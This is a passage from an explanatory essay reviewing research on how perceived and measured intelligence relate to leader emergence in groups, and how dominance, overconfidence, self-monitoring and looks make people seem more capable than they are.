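Averaging several observers' judgments would raise accuracy from .20 for one observer to .29 for three and .41 for twenty, if agreement between observers is also .20. These assumed values are close to the accuracy of .22 that Carney and colleagues found and the agreement of .19 among the raters in the twin study. With these values, accuracy could not exceed .45 however many observers were added, because averaging removes only the errors that observers don't share. If they all think attractive people are clever, for example, adding more observers won't correct that bias.

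This explains why Smith's teammates may have done better than a single stranger. When three teammates rate each man, the formula predicts a correlation of .29 between their ratings and his test score, and Smith found .31. The match is partly luck, since the contrast Smith built into each group probably made the men easier to tell apart. Still, it suggests that working together for 45 minutes gave the teammates no great advantage over people who watch a short video.

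Knowing someone well doesn't seem to help much either. Kleisner and colleagues cite a correlation of .31 between measured intelligence and ratings by close acquaintances, and Bratko, Pocrnić and Butković (2020), in *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence*, cite .29. Both figures appear to come from Borkenau and Liebler's 1993 study. Strangers in that study who watched the films with sound did slightly better, at .38. Acquaintances know far more about the person, but they may compare that person with their own friends, whereas the strangers compared everyone in the films with one another. People are no better at judging themselves. Bratko and colleagues report that self-ratings usually correlate about .30 with test scores.

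### A parallel in dating

Driebe and colleagues studied whether people find intelligence attractive in a partner and found the same difference between measured and perceived intelligence that appears in research on leaders. In their first study, 88 men took eight intelligence tests, and the researchers filmed them reading newspaper headlines, miming a word and trying to make an experimenter laugh. One group of women rated the men's intelligence, and other women rated their appeal as partners.

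Men who seemed more intelligent were more appealing to the women, but men who scored higher on the tests were, if anything, slightly less appealing. The women also rated funnier men as more intelligent, although funniness had no reliable relationship with the test scores.

In the second study, 763 students at an Australian university each went on about three speed dates, lasting three minutes each, and rated every partner. Perceived intelligence again predicted a partner's appeal, with a coefficient of .30, but measured intelligence did not (-.01). Part of the .30 could be common-method variance, because the same person rated both the partner's intelligence and the partner's appeal. The first study avoided that problem by having separate groups of women rate the two, and perceived intelligence still predicted appeal, though less strongly (.17).

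The gap between measured and perceived intelligence also appears in dating, and it seems to be wider there, since higher test scores do slightly improve people's chances of becoming leaders. A group with a problem to solve may have more use for intelligence than someone on a three-minute date does.

### How strong is the link?

A fair estimate of the correlation between perceived and measured intelligence is about .2 for a single observer who has seen and heard someone briefly. For the pooled ratings of several observers, it is about .3, with a defensible range of .2 to .4. The correlation is lower for pooled ratings based on photographs alone, perhaps .1 to .2.

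The correlation from the speed dates falls below this range, at .12 after averaging each person's ratings. But the intelligence test was a 20-question vocabulary quiz, and the couples could talk about anything they liked. Range restriction probably lowers the correlations in all these studies a little, since most of the people judged were students or other young adults.

If perceived and measured intelligence correlate at .3, then in a random pair, the person who seems more intelligent has the higher test score about 60% of the time. In a group of four, the member who seems most intelligent has the highest score about 37% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

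Accuracy should be nearer the top of the range when observers hear people speak, especially if the speakers have to read or explain something difficult and the observers attend to the content. Seeing someone in several situations probably helps too, though the evidence for this is weaker. Borkenau, Mauer and colleagues found that judgments of personality improved as observers saw more episodes, with little further gain after six. Judgments of intelligence should improve in the same way to some extent, because a person who tells jokes badly may be good at solving a logical problem.

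The middle value, .3, also closely fits the meta-analysis by Judge and colleagues. If high test scores helped people become leaders only by making them seem intelligent, the correlation between scores and emergence should be about .3 times .60, or .18, and the meta-analysis found .19. The same calculation did not match the results from Smith's groups. It also assumes that the .60 is accurate. If common-method variance inflated that figure, the product falls further below .19, and ability must also help people become leaders in ways that don't depend on seeming intelligent.

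## Does seeming intelligent make leaders, or does leading make people seem intelligent?

Suppose the four students on the video call choose Ben as their leader, and his teammates also rate him the most intelligent. They may have chosen him because they thought he was clever, in which case Ana's higher test score could help her only as far as the others noticed her intelligence. Or Ben may have started organizing the discussion, and the others may have assumed that anyone who runs a discussion must be clever. Or they may have liked him and rated him highly on every question, without either judgment leading to the other.

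All three accounts predict a high correlation between perceived intelligence and leader emergence, such as the .60 that Judge and colleagues reported, but they differ on whether someone who learned to seem cleverer would gain influence. That person would if people follow those who seem clever, but might gain none if leading makes people seem clever or if the two ratings correlate only because they come from the same source.

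### Ability that helps only when it shows

Rubin, Bartels and Bommer (2002), in *Are leaders smarter or do they just seem that way?*, tested whether intelligence helps people to lead through the impression it makes. They studied 347 business undergraduates at a large university in the American Midwest. During a course on organizational behaviour, the students took part in an assessment centre, a series of exercises, such as group discussions and simulated office tasks, in which people show how they would act at work.

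Earlier work had linked leadership in small groups to intelligence and to self-monitoring, the habit of watching how one comes across and adjusting to suit the company. The researchers proposed that both traits affect leadership through a mediator, perceived intellectual competence. Their model fitted the data quite well, and they concluded that the perception of competence might be an important mechanism by which people become leaders in small groups.

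Self-monitoring is a useful addition to the model because it gives people a second way to seem able. One student may impress the group by solving the problem, and another by noticing how others react and adjusting to them. In this model, the group rewards the impression in both cases.

The "might" in the conclusion is appropriate. A mediation model fits when the correlations have the right sizes, but researchers choose the causal order before they test the model. A good fit means the data are compatible with the impression coming first, but students could still have judged their leaders competent after following them.

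In *Looking Down*, Melwani, Mueller and Overbeck (2012) offer better evidence that seeming intelligent can come before leading. They studied contempt and compassion, which seem like opposites, though whoever shows either emotion appears better placed than the person it is directed at. In one study, 100 students talked to an interviewer about the pros and cons of coming to college, for about two minutes on average. Four trained raters scored the emotions on video, using signs such as a tightened lip corner on one side of the face (contempt) or slanted eyebrows and a head tilted forward (compassion). Four other raters, who didn't know the students, judged their leadership qualities.

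Students who showed more contempt or compassion seemed more like leaders. Anger and love, which involve no comparison with others, had no such link. The pattern also appeared in student work groups whose members rated one another over several weeks. In a further study, Melwani and her co-authors found that showing contempt or compassion made people seem more intelligent, which in turn made them seem more like leaders.

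The interviewed students had no group to lead, so leading can't have made them look good. Different people rated the emotions and the leadership, so one rater's general liking for a student can't explain the link between those ratings either. But the last step, from seeming intelligent to seeming like a leader, still connects two impressions, and doesn't show that anyone would have followed these students' instructions.

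### Working through the arithmetic

If measured intelligence helps people become leaders only by making them seem intelligent, its expected correlation with becoming a leader is .18, close to the observed .19. Another way to show this is with a partial correlation, which is the correlation two things would have among people who are all alike on a third.

Call the correlation between test score and perceived intelligence *a* (.30), the one between perceived intelligence and emergence *b* (.60), and the one between test score and emergence *c* (.19). The partial correlation between test score and emergence, among people who seem equally intelligent, is

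(c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) = (.19 − .18) / √(.91 × .64) = .01

So if two people seem equally intelligent, knowing which of them has the higher score says almost nothing about which will lead. The reverse calculation compares people with equal test scores and asks how far seeming intelligent still goes with leading:

(b − ac) / √((1 − a²)(1 − c²)) = (.60 − .057) / √(.91 × .964) = .58

The correlation between perceived intelligence and becoming a leader falls only slightly. Taken at face value, these results mean that intelligence helps a person become a leader only if others notice it.

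However, they depend heavily on the value of *a*. The table varies only *a* and holds the other two correlations at .60 and .19.

| Correlation between test score and perceived intelligence | Expected correlation between test score and emergence | Partial correlation between test score and emergence |
|---|---|---|
| .20 | .12 | .09 |
| .30 | .18 | .01 |
| .40 | .24 | −.07 |
| .50 | .30 | −.16 |

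If measured and perceived intelligence correlate at .20, measured intelligence still slightly predicts leadership after controlling for perceived intelligence. Its partial correlation turns negative just above .30, so at .40 or .50, among people who seem equally intelligent, those with higher test scores would be less likely to lead. The partial correlation for perceived intelligence stays between .58 and .59 in every row.

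The close match at .3 is partly luck, since the studies of accuracy support anything from about .2 to .4. It also combines an uncorrected correlation, the .3, with two averages that were corrected for measurement error, the .60 and the .19. With the reliabilities from the earlier example (.90 for a test and .70 for a rating), .3 becomes .38, and the partial correlation for test scores drops from slightly positive to −.05, which is still close to zero.

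Smith's correlations give test scores a partial correlation of .32 with leadership. In his groups, ability seems to have helped a good deal even among men whose teammates thought them equally bright. The contrasts he built into each group make that figure too high for ordinary groups, but it is much higher than .01.

### The same numbers in a different causal order

Even if all three correlations were exactly right, they would not show what causes what. The following table gives three causal accounts that reproduce them. Each number is a standardized effect, which is how many standard deviations one variable rises when another rises by one, with other influences held constant.

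| Account | Effects |
|---|---|
| People follow those who seem intelligent | Ability on perceived intelligence .30; perceived intelligence on leadership .60 |
| Leading makes people seem intelligent | Ability on leadership .19; leadership on perceived intelligence .56; ability on perceived intelligence .19 |
| A general good impression raises both ratings | Ability on the general impression .31; the impression on rated intelligence .97 and on rated leadership .62 |

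If leading comes first and makes people seem intelligent, ability raises perceived intelligence by .19 directly and by another .11 through leadership (.19 × .56), for a total of .30. Leadership and perceived intelligence correlate .60 once their shared link with ability is added to the .56. This account fits the correlations even though it assumes that nobody gains influence by seeming intelligent.

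The last account, in which teammates form one favourable or unfavourable view of each person and express it on both questionnaires, also fits exactly. In this account, the intelligence rating measures almost nothing but that view (.97), while the leadership rating reflects it less closely.

The simplest account is that people follow those who seem intelligent. It needs two effects, while the others need three, but simplicity is a weak reason to choose it when there are only three correlations to explain. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to change one variable and see whether the others change, or at least take the two ratings from different people.

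### Good results make leaders look better

When researchers change what people believe about their group's results, the members also describe one another differently. Staw (1974, published as an article in 1975) argued in *Attribution of the "causes" of performance* that this could undermine the many studies of organizations that asked members to describe their group and then correlated the answers with its performance. Rensis Likert, for example, had found that close-knit groups performed better. But if members already knew how their group had done, they might have called it close-knit because it had succeeded.

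*The Attribution Process and Organization Research* (McElroy, 1979) describes how Staw tested this. Students worked in groups on a task of about thirty minutes. Staw then gave them false feedback, telling groups at random that they had done well or badly. Students told they had done well attributed more favourable traits to themselves, their teammates and the group as a whole, although their groups had not performed significantly better.

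Downey, Chacko and McElroy repeated the experiment with groups whose members had known one another for longer than thirty minutes, and feedback biased their descriptions just as strongly. This is surprising, because people who have just met may rely on feedback for lack of other information, and a group with a longer history might be less influenced by it. But the result fits the earlier finding that acquaintances judge intelligence no better than strangers do.

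In his own experiment, McElroy replaced some of Staw's single questions with better-tested questionnaires, including ones on the leader's behaviour. The effect of feedback on ratings of the leader depended partly on how involved the raters were in the task and in the group, so some members' ratings may be more reliable than others'.

In a 1977 study by Rush, Thomas and Lord, people who learned that a leader's group had done well described that leader's behaviour more favourably. Antonakis builds this finding into a general theory of leadership, in which traits can matter by two routes. On the "actuality" route, a trait such as intelligence gives someone useful skills. On the "ascription" route, observers choose someone because a trait fits what they expect of a leader, whether or not it is useful. When an organization does well, observers also credit its leader with whatever traits they believe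 bring success.

People rank intelligence as the most typical trait of a leader, so they are likely to credit it when a leader succeeds. After a division has a good year, its manager may seem smarter to colleagues than a year earlier.

Feedback of this kind can't explain much of the correlation in a short leaderless group discussion, though, because the members often don't know how well they did. In Smith's toy business they probably had some idea. But everyone in a group shares the group's result, so it can make one member seem cleverer than the rest only if the others give that member most of the credit.

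### The questioner looks clever

Holding a role can also make a person seem clever when there is no result to explain. In an experiment by the psychologists Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz, pairs of people played a quiz game, with one of each pair chosen at random to ask the questions. The questioners wrote difficult questions from their own knowledge, and their partners often failed to answer them. Afterwards the answerers thought the questioners were more knowledgeable, although chance had decided which of them could show what they knew.

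Something similar may happen to Ben. Whoever runs a discussion chooses the topics, asks others for their views and sums up, and seldom has to answer a question he didn't choose.

Gibbins and Walker (1996), in *Social roles, social norms, and self-presentation in the quiz effect*, suggested that politeness could produce the same pattern. Questioners don't rate themselves as much cleverer than their partners, and answerers rate the questioners higher, as people trying to be modest would. If so, the answerers may not really believe that the questioners are cleverer.

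More recent experiments suggest that modesty is probably not the whole explanation. Terache, Demoulin and Yzerbyt (2020), in *Warmth and Competence in Interpersonal Comparisons*, ran three versions of the quiz game. In two of them, observers who were not playing also rated the players. These observers had no reason to be modest on a player's behalf, but they found the questioners more competent, as the answerers did. The questioners themselves did not.

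The quiz shows that a randomly assigned role can change how able its holder seems, even to people who watched the whole thing. But the quiz didn't involve a group choosing a leader, and the questioner had no authority over anyone. Some of the correlation between leading and seeming intelligent very probably exists because leading makes people seem more intelligent. We can't tell from these experiments how much, because none of them measured this effect in a group that was free to choose its own leader.

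Seeming intelligent and leading can also reinforce each other. McElroy proposed a cycle in which people attribute a result to the traits of those involved, then treat them accordingly, which makes the next result fit the explanation. If Ben's teammates think he is clever after the first task, they may let him speak first in the second, which gives him another chance to look clever. By the end of the term, it would be hard to tell whether he seemed clever or began leading first.

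### One rater, two ratings

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that flight commanders' ratings of aviation cadets for physique, intelligence, leadership and character showed surprisingly high correlations, all of much the same size. He concluded that the officers had formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every rating, and he called this a halo.

The .60 links intelligence and leadership, two of the four qualities in Thorndike's ratings. Smith's results also look like a halo effect, since seeming intelligent, dominant or self-assured went with high leadership ratings almost equally. If teammates had weighed the three qualities separately, it would be a coincidence for all three to matter about the same amount.

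The halo effect is only one source of common-method variance. Some people rate everyone highly. Others want their answers to look consistent, so after ranking someone first for leadership, they are reluctant to rank him second for intelligence. Group members asked to rank one another on both traits may also copy their first ranking to save effort.

The usual correction for measurement error can make this problem worse. It assumes that the errors in the two measures are uncorrelated, which is reasonable for a test score and a teammate's rating. But when the same teammate rates both intelligence and leadership, the errors tend to be correlated.

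For example, suppose that how intelligent people seem to a group truly correlates .40 with how far the group sees them as leaders. Suppose also that 70 percent of the variance in each rating reflects the group's shared view and 30 percent reflects the quirks of the individual rater. If those quirks correlate .50, because a rater who overrates Ben on one thing tends to overrate him on the other, then the observed correlation is

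.70 × .40 + .30 × .50 = .43

An analyst who sees a reliability of .70 for each measure would divide .43 by .70 and report a correlation of .61, when the true correlation is .40. The reported value is almost identical to the meta-analytic figure of .60. The values in this example are invented, and averaging several teammates' ratings would reduce the effect of each rater's quirks. But the invented values are not extreme, so the meta-analytic figure could be 50% larger than the true correlation.

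The other correction, for range restriction, is hard to interpret for ratings. Test publishers know how widely scores vary in the population, so an analyst can work out whether a sample of students varies less. Nobody has comparable figures for how intelligent people seem to their teammates. Judge and colleagues' correction raised the .60 to .65, which by the standard formula implies that ratings in these studies varied about 88 percent as much as they would in the general population. Nobody can check that percentage without population figures, so .60 is the safer estimate.

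### Nine correlations

A more basic weakness of the .60 is that the nine correlations behind it vary widely. Its 80 percent credibility interval runs from roughly .25 to .95, so in one setting out of ten the true correlation would be below .25, which is not much above the average for test scores. In another one in ten, it would be above .95, and the two ratings would be practically the same.

An interval that wide implies that true correlations vary between settings with a standard deviation of about .27. An average over nine such settings has a standard error of about .09 (.27 divided by the square root of nine), even if every study is large enough to make chance within it negligible. The average for all settings could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about .4 to .8. Multiplying that by an accuracy of .2 to .4 gives an expected correlation between test scores and emergence of .08 to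 about .3. The observed .19 is well within that range, but so would be most other figures that the meta-analysis might have found.

The .60 for perceived intelligence and the .19 for test scores also come mostly from different studies, with nine correlations behind the first and 65 behind the second. If the nine came from groups with unusually clear leaders, any measure of intelligence would have predicted leadership well in them. Smith's groups, with their built-in contrasts, show that this can happen. But Smith also found a gap of .35 within a single set of men, so the gap doesn't come only from comparing different samples.

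Judge and colleagues were aware of these limits and called for research that measures intelligence both ways and compares both measures with objective outcomes. No study of leader emergence since then seems to have done exactly this, but two lines of research have each done part of it.

### When strangers do the rating

In elections, voters choose the leader, and researchers can ask other people how able the candidates look. Antonakis and Jacquart (2010) review a series of such studies in *The Far Side of Leadership*. The first, by Alexander Todorov and colleagues in 2005, showed people photographs of the winner and the runner-up in races for the US Congress. The participants knew nothing else about the candidates, and the researchers discarded answers from anyone who recognized a face. Judgments of which candidate looked more competent matched the result in about 70% of races and correlated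 .44 with the margin of victory. Judgments made after seeing the photographs for only one second also predicted the results.

The participants rated seven traits, including intelligence, but only competence predicted the results when the researchers analyzed all seven together. Perceived competence is closely related to perceived intelligence, but they are not the same.

This design removes the shared rater and much of the effect of leading on impressions. Politicians in office might look more competent because they have better photographs or because people have seen them on television in an official role. So Antonakis and his colleague Olaf Dalgas used only French parliamentary races in which the sitting member had lost, and asked Swiss students to judge the faces. The students still picked the winner 72% of the time. The researchers then had 681 children, aged 5 to 13, play a computer game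 about sailing from Troy to Ithaca and choose one of the two candidates as captain of their boat. The children picked the winner 71% of the time.

Antonakis and Jacquart take these results to mean that voters rely on looks when they know little else. They reject the idea that the faces reveal real competence, partly because small children have had hardly any chance to learn what an able leader looks like. Research on photographs supports their view, since how intelligent a face looks is only weakly related to the person's IQ.

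The results don't prove that candidates won because of their faces. A party may save its most presentable candidates for the seats it expects to win, which would link looks to victory even if no voter cared about looks. Voters also differ from teammates, who can hear one another argue. Still, the correlation of .44 between looking competent and winning is strong evidence that the link exists outside questionnaires, because it comes from separate raters and real elections.

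Research on dating by Driebe and colleagues also suggests how much a shared rater matters. The coefficients for perceived intelligence were .30 with a shared rater and .17 with separate raters, about two-fifths lower. They come from separate studies with different methods, but the drop is roughly in line with the one from .61 to .40 in the invented example.

### When nobody does the rating

Prüfer (2019) pointed out in *Emergence of Leadership* that most research asks group members who the leader was, and that their answers may reflect their picture of a typical leader rather than what anyone did. She measured behaviour instead of using leadership ratings, and divided emergence into two parts: whether a person tries to lead, and whether the others then follow.

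In the first of two studies, 392 students worked in groups of four to estimate things such as a person's height. In the second, 380 students discussed what to do in the wilderness, for example how to cross a river. Extraverts and students who considered themselves competent tried to lead more often, but neither trait made others more likely to follow them. General intelligence, measured beforehand, predicted both whether students tried to lead and whether others followed.

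Prüfer's result counts against the view that ability matters only by improving the general impression people report on a questionnaire. The study measured leadership without asking for anyone's opinion, and the more intelligent students still attracted more followers. Teammates may have followed these students because they seemed clever or because their proposals made sense. On a task like crossing a river, people can recognize a good plan without judging the intelligence of whoever proposed it.

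Who counts as a leader can also depend on whether researchers use ratings or observed behaviour. Prüfer describes an earlier experiment in which groups of four students ranked items saved from a shipwreck and then rated one another as leaders. Narcissistic students got higher ratings. Prüfer could not reproduce this effect in her own groups, where she recorded what people did. The two studies also used different tasks, so the change of measure may not explain the different results. But it's possible that some people are better at being remembered as the leader than at getting others to follow them.

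No study has yet put these pieces together. Researchers would need to test everyone's intelligence, have one set of observers rate how intelligent each person seems before the group begins, and then record whose proposals the group adopts. If perceived intelligence still predicted adoption about three times as strongly as test scores did, the gap could not be due to people seeming intelligent because they led.

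### How much of the gap can each account explain?

The gap to explain is .41, the difference between .60 and .19. The election studies and the dating research both suggest that the higher figure falls when one group rates the person and another does the choosing. The election studies put it at .44, and reducing .60 in the same proportion as in the dating research gives .34. On that rough basis, having the same people rate and choose, together with the effect of leading on impressions, accounts for .15 to .25 of the gap, or about half.

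Shared raters probably account for most of that half, at least in short experiments, where group members have little time to revise their opinion of someone who takes charge. The balance may well be different in a company, where colleagues know who holds which title and how each division did last year, so leading has years to affect their impressions. Nobody has directly measured how much shared raters or the effect of leading contributes.

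That leaves the other half to be explained by people following those who seem intelligent. This would explain why test scores predict emergence so weakly, since people can follow only the ability they notice, and they are bad at noticing it. But it would not explain all of the .19 correlation between test scores and emergence. If the true correlation between seeming intelligent and emerging as a leader is about .4, multiplying it by the .3 correlation between test scores and seeming intelligent gives .12. The remaining .07 must come from ability that helps in other ways, such as producing a plan that works. Seeming intelligent would still matter about twice as much as scoring well on a test, rather than three times as much.

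## What makes people look more capable than they are, and do groups correct the mistake?

Ben seems cleverer than Ana although she has the higher test score, so something other than intelligence must be impressing his teammates. It could be a dominant manner, overconfidence, a talent for reading the audience, or good looks. Psychologists have studied how much each of these raises a person's standing in a group, and whether groups notice their mistake once they have evidence of who is right.

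### Dominance

Dominant people are forceful and like to take charge, and they regularly gain influence in groups. Most theories of groups had trouble explaining this, because they held that people also need skills that are useful to the group. In *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, Anderson and Kilduff (2009) suggested that dominant people only have to look skilled, and that their usual behaviour has this effect.

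Anderson and Kilduff tested this in two studies of small groups. In the first, university students had 45 minutes to lay the groundwork for a business and then rated one another on intelligence, judgment and other traits, according to Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts*. In the second, groups competed to solve maths problems while a camera recorded them, according to PsyBlog. The researchers measured dominance with a personality questionnaire, and actual ability with measures that included scores on the SAT, the US university admissions test.

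More dominant students got higher ratings for competence, even after the researchers controlled for ability. The ratings came from teammates, from other students who observed the groups and from research staff. The observers and staff hadn't followed anyone, so loyalty to an accepted leader can't explain their ratings. The dominance scores and competence ratings also came from different sources, which avoids the main problem with the .60 correlation between perceived intelligence and leadership.

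The leaders' SAT scores were on average the same as everyone else's. This doesn't contradict the small advantage for intelligent people in the meta-analysis by Judge and colleagues, because a correlation of .19 is easy to miss in a few dozen small groups.

Anderson and Kilduff then counted what each student did on the recordings. Dominant students more often did things that signal competence, such as offering answers, and teammates rated the students who did these things as more competent. In Management Issues' *Survival of the loudest*, Anderson says the most dominant quarter of students gave answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36%, though the two groups were equally competent. On 94% of the maths problems, the first answer anyone proposed became the group's final answer. Anderson told Scientific American that dominant people took charge mainly because "they jumped in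 first and nobody questioned what they said".

The talkative students also gave more wrong answers than the quieter ones, but their teammates still thought they were the smartest. Someone who answers more often will usually be both right and wrong more often, so the teammates did not necessarily ignore the evidence. Suppose dominant and quiet students are each right 60% of the time when they answer. Over 50 problems, a student who answers 63% of them gives about 19 right answers and 13 wrong ones, while a student who answers 36% gives about 11 right and 7 wrong. Teammates who remember the right answers and forget the wrong ones will conclude that the dominant student is much more capable, even though both are equally reliable.

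MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues found in *Testing the babble hypothesis* (2020) that people who speak for longer are more likely to emerge as leaders, even after accounting for intelligence and personality.

People can gain influence by being useful as well as by being dominant. Cheng et al. (2013) had undergraduates in newly formed groups rate one another on dominance and on prestige, which is the respect people earn through skill or knowledge. Both predicted influence over the group's decisions. According to the review *Dominance and prestige*, prestigious members' contributions to the task explained their influence, while dominant members seem to have gained theirs by talking more and being assertive.

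These studies only measured dominance, so some other trait that goes with it could explain the results. An experiment by Kilduff and Galinsky, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Appearances Really Count When Rising to the Top*, comes closer to showing a cause. They put some people into a "promotion-focused" mindset, in which people think about what they hope to achieve rather than what they have to avoid. Groups then had 20 minutes to rank 13 items, such as employees and industry contacts, by importance. Teammates saw the promotion-focused people as more proactive and gave them more respect and influence. People who had just done a writing exercise that made them feel powerful or happy also gained status, though a few minutes of writing can't have made them more intelligent. Other researchers have often failed to repeat results that depend on briefly shifting people's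 mindset, so this finding needs support from further experiments.

### Overconfidence

An overconfident person sincerely believes that he is better than he is, which may make him more convincing than someone who is merely forceful and may know that he is guessing.

Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy (2012), in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, proposed that people so often overrate themselves because doing so brings them status. In one of their six studies, more than 200 MBA students who worked together in project teams marked which names, events and works of literature they recognized on a list of historical items. Some of the items, such as "Queen Shaddock", didn't exist. Students who claimed to recognize more of the invented items were overconfident about their knowledge, and they had higher status in their teams by the end of the term.

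Another of the six studies applied the lens model. Overconfident students spoke more often, used a confident tone of voice, offered more answers and seemed calm and relaxed. Their partners took these behaviors as signs of competence. But the behaviors correlated more strongly with confidence than with ability, so the partners couldn't tell justified confidence from overconfidence. In a further study, the researchers experimentally raised some participants' confidence, and these participants also gained status. This makes it less likely that overconfident people gain status only because of some other trait, such as extraversion.

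The last two studies tested the reverse, whether wanting status makes people overconfident. Mayiwar and colleagues (2026) repeated the first of these in *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* and got the same result. FORRT's *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, an entry in a database of replications, gives a standardized coefficient of .19 with the original measure of desire for status and .31 with an alternative one. The replication doesn't test whether overconfidence brings status, which is the half of the theory that matters for leader emergence.

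In most of the 2012 studies, teammates had little chance to learn how good anyone really was, which left open whether overconfident people lose standing once they are found out. *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013) tested this by showing group members how overconfident people had actually performed. In three studies, group members still viewed these people positively after learning they were overconfident. If this holds generally, overrating oneself does little harm to a person's standing, even when others learn of it.

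People don't always correct the mistake, even after they see how everyone performed. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is overconfidence a social liability?*, had participants judge possible collaborators or advisers who were either overconfident or cautious. Some expressed their confidence in words and others only through their manner. Overconfidence helped at first in both cases. After participants learned how everyone had performed, they thought less of people who had made overconfident claims than of cautious people, but they still preferred overconfident people to cautious ones if the overconfidence had shown only in their manner. A calm voice makes no specific claim that a score could refute, unlike a statement such as "I'm sure I got 95% of these right."

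Ben can use this to avoid being caught. If he says that the oxygen tanks certainly matter most, he may be embarrassed when his answer is checked against the expert list. He can get much of the same benefit without claiming to be certain by leaning back, speaking evenly and saying "let's start with the oxygen".

### Reading the audience, and looking the part

Self-monitoring is a more flexible way to make a good impression, because it means adjusting one's behavior to suit the people present. In *Do Chameleons Lead Better?*, Lei, Wang and Pinto (2023) pooled research on self-monitoring and leadership from 55 samples totaling 9,029 people.

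Across 25 samples with 3,355 people, the average correlation between leader emergence and scores on questionnaires about adapting to one's audience was .145, or .17 after correcting for measurement error. The comparable figure for intelligence tests is .19, so these questionnaires predict who will emerge as leader almost as well as intelligence tests do. The 80 percent credibility interval runs from .05 to .30, and the result depends somewhat on the questionnaire. The average was .27 with a shortened version of the original scale but only .09 with the original, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

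Lei and colleagues also compared the results according to who had rated the leader.

| Who rated the leader | Self-monitoring and emergence | Self-monitoring and effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Peers | .16 | no separate estimate |
| Outside observers | .18 | no separate estimate |
| Subordinates | .14 (not significant) | .03 (not significant) |
| Supervisors | no separate estimate | .07 (not significant) |
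| The leaders themselves | .27 | .22 |

Across all raters, self-monitoring had a corrected correlation of .12 with effectiveness, but the right-hand column shows that much of this came from leaders who rated themselves. Their subordinates and superiors saw almost no difference in effectiveness between leaders high and low in self-monitoring. Lei and colleagues call people who are better at looking like leaders than at leading "over-emergers", and conclude that people high in self-monitoring are likely to be among them.

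The evidence that subordinates are not fooled by these leaders is weaker for emergence than for effectiveness. The subordinates' correlation for emergence is .14, which is close to the figure for peers and comes from only two samples totaling 174 people. The samples for effectiveness are larger and the near-zero correlations are more convincing, though they are based on ratings rather than group results.

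Psychologists had argued for years about why anyone would follow a high self-monitor, someone who adjusts their behavior to suit the people around them. Arthur Bedeian was puzzled because the typical high self-monitor didn't resemble any real leader he knew. David Day replied that people like and identify with high self-monitors, who are better at meeting others' expectations. The meta-analysis suggests that both had a point, since Day was describing how high self-monitors become leaders, and Bedeian what they are like in the role.

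Attractive adults look more intelligent but don't have higher IQs. *The Beauty Bias and Leader Emergence* (2025), a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Management*, covers attractiveness, a trait that researchers and practitioners have often overlooked.

If attractiveness helps people become leaders only by making them seem intelligent, its expected correlation with emergence is the correlation between attractiveness and seeming intelligent (.34 in the photographs of twins) times the correlation between seeming intelligent and emerging as leader. Using .4 for the second, to allow for inflation from shared raters, gives about .14, a little less than the figure for self-monitoring. Looks probably affect judgments of intelligence less when people can also hear one another, which would lower the estimate, but people may also follow attractive members simply because they like them, which would raise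 it.

In their meta-analysis *Physical Attractiveness and Intellectual Competence*, Jackson, Hunter and Hodge (1995) found that people judged attractive adults to be more competent. This bias was weaker, but did not disappear, when people had explicit information about a person's competence.

### When teammates can check the answer

How capable people look should differ most from how capable they are when answers are hard to check, when people have known each other only briefly and when nobody learns how well they did. A leaderless group discussion in a laboratory usually meets all three conditions, so the typical study of leader emergence probably overstates how much looking capable matters in a team that works together for years on problems with clear answers.

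Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks*, listed four conditions that make an answer checkable in a group. The members must share a system for solving the problem, such as the rules of algebra, and have enough information to solve it. A member who has the right answer must have the ability, time and motivation to explain it, and the members who are wrong must understand enough to recognize that it is right.

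When a problem meets these conditions, one member with the right answer can often persuade the whole group, whatever that member's manner. On general knowledge questions, a member who is right usually needs at least one other to agree. The moon exercise is closer to a general knowledge question. Ana may know that a magnetic compass is nearly useless on the moon, but unless someone else on the call knows it too, the others have no more reason to believe her than to believe Ben.

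Prüfer's finding that more intelligent students attracted more followers fits this picture. Anderson and Kilduff's second study fits less well, because the dominant students seemed more capable than they were even though the groups were solving maths problems, which are among the easiest to check. However, the groups were racing one another and nearly always kept the first answer anyone offered, so they may not have stopped to check it. It's also possible that most of the first answers were right, in which case the groups were sensible to accept them and went wrong only in giving too much credit to whoever spoke first.

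### Finding the most expert member

Henry, Strickland and colleagues (1996) found in *Helping groups determine their most accurate member* that groups picked out their most accurate member more often than chance, even when nobody told them the correct answers. Feedback on the correct answers helped groups identify that member.

Groups also use expertise when someone points it out. In *The effects of member expertise on group decision-making and performance* (Bonner, Baumann and Dalal, 2002), groups played Mastermind, a game in which players deduce a hidden code. Groups that were told beforehand which member had performed best alone gave that member's ideas more weight than did groups that had to work it out themselves.

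But people don't always act on what they know about who is better. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, studied pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China who had to spot a faint target on a screen and then combine their judgments. The partners treated each other too much like equals: the less accurate one gave their own opinion too much weight, and the more accurate one gave theirs too little. They did this even when they received feedback on how each of them was doing, and when better joint decisions earned them more money. Perhaps people would rather make a few more mistakes than tell a partner that their opinion counts for less.

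This bias favours everyone who is less able than the best member, whether or not they look capable. Still, it limits how much influence people can gain through ability, even in a pair that has all the evidence it needs.

Another obstacle is that a little feedback isn't very informative. Suppose Ana gets 70% of problems right and Ben 60%, a useful difference in ability. If both answer every problem, Ana has only about a 68% chance of having the better record after 10 problems, counting a tie as a coin flip. Her chance rises to 85% after 50 problems and 93% after 100. Many laboratory groups work on fewer than ten problems, and a management team may make only a few decisions a year whose results are clear. If Ben has the more impressive manner, it can easily influence such a team more than Ana's record, which would take years to become convincing.

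Extra feedback may even mislead the group if Ben answers more often. Suppose he answers 63% of the problems and Ana answers 36%, as Anderson's dominant and less dominant students did. Over 50 problems, Ben gives about 19 right answers and Ana about 13. Teammates who count right answers will grow more certain that Ben is more able. To see that Ana is more reliable, they have to divide each person's right answers by their total answers, which few people do in their heads during a meeting.

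### What happens over time

Acquaintances judge a person's intelligence no better than strangers do, but they may never have worked with that person on anything difficult. Teammates who share a task for weeks learn who prepares, who gets their work done and who was wrong last time.

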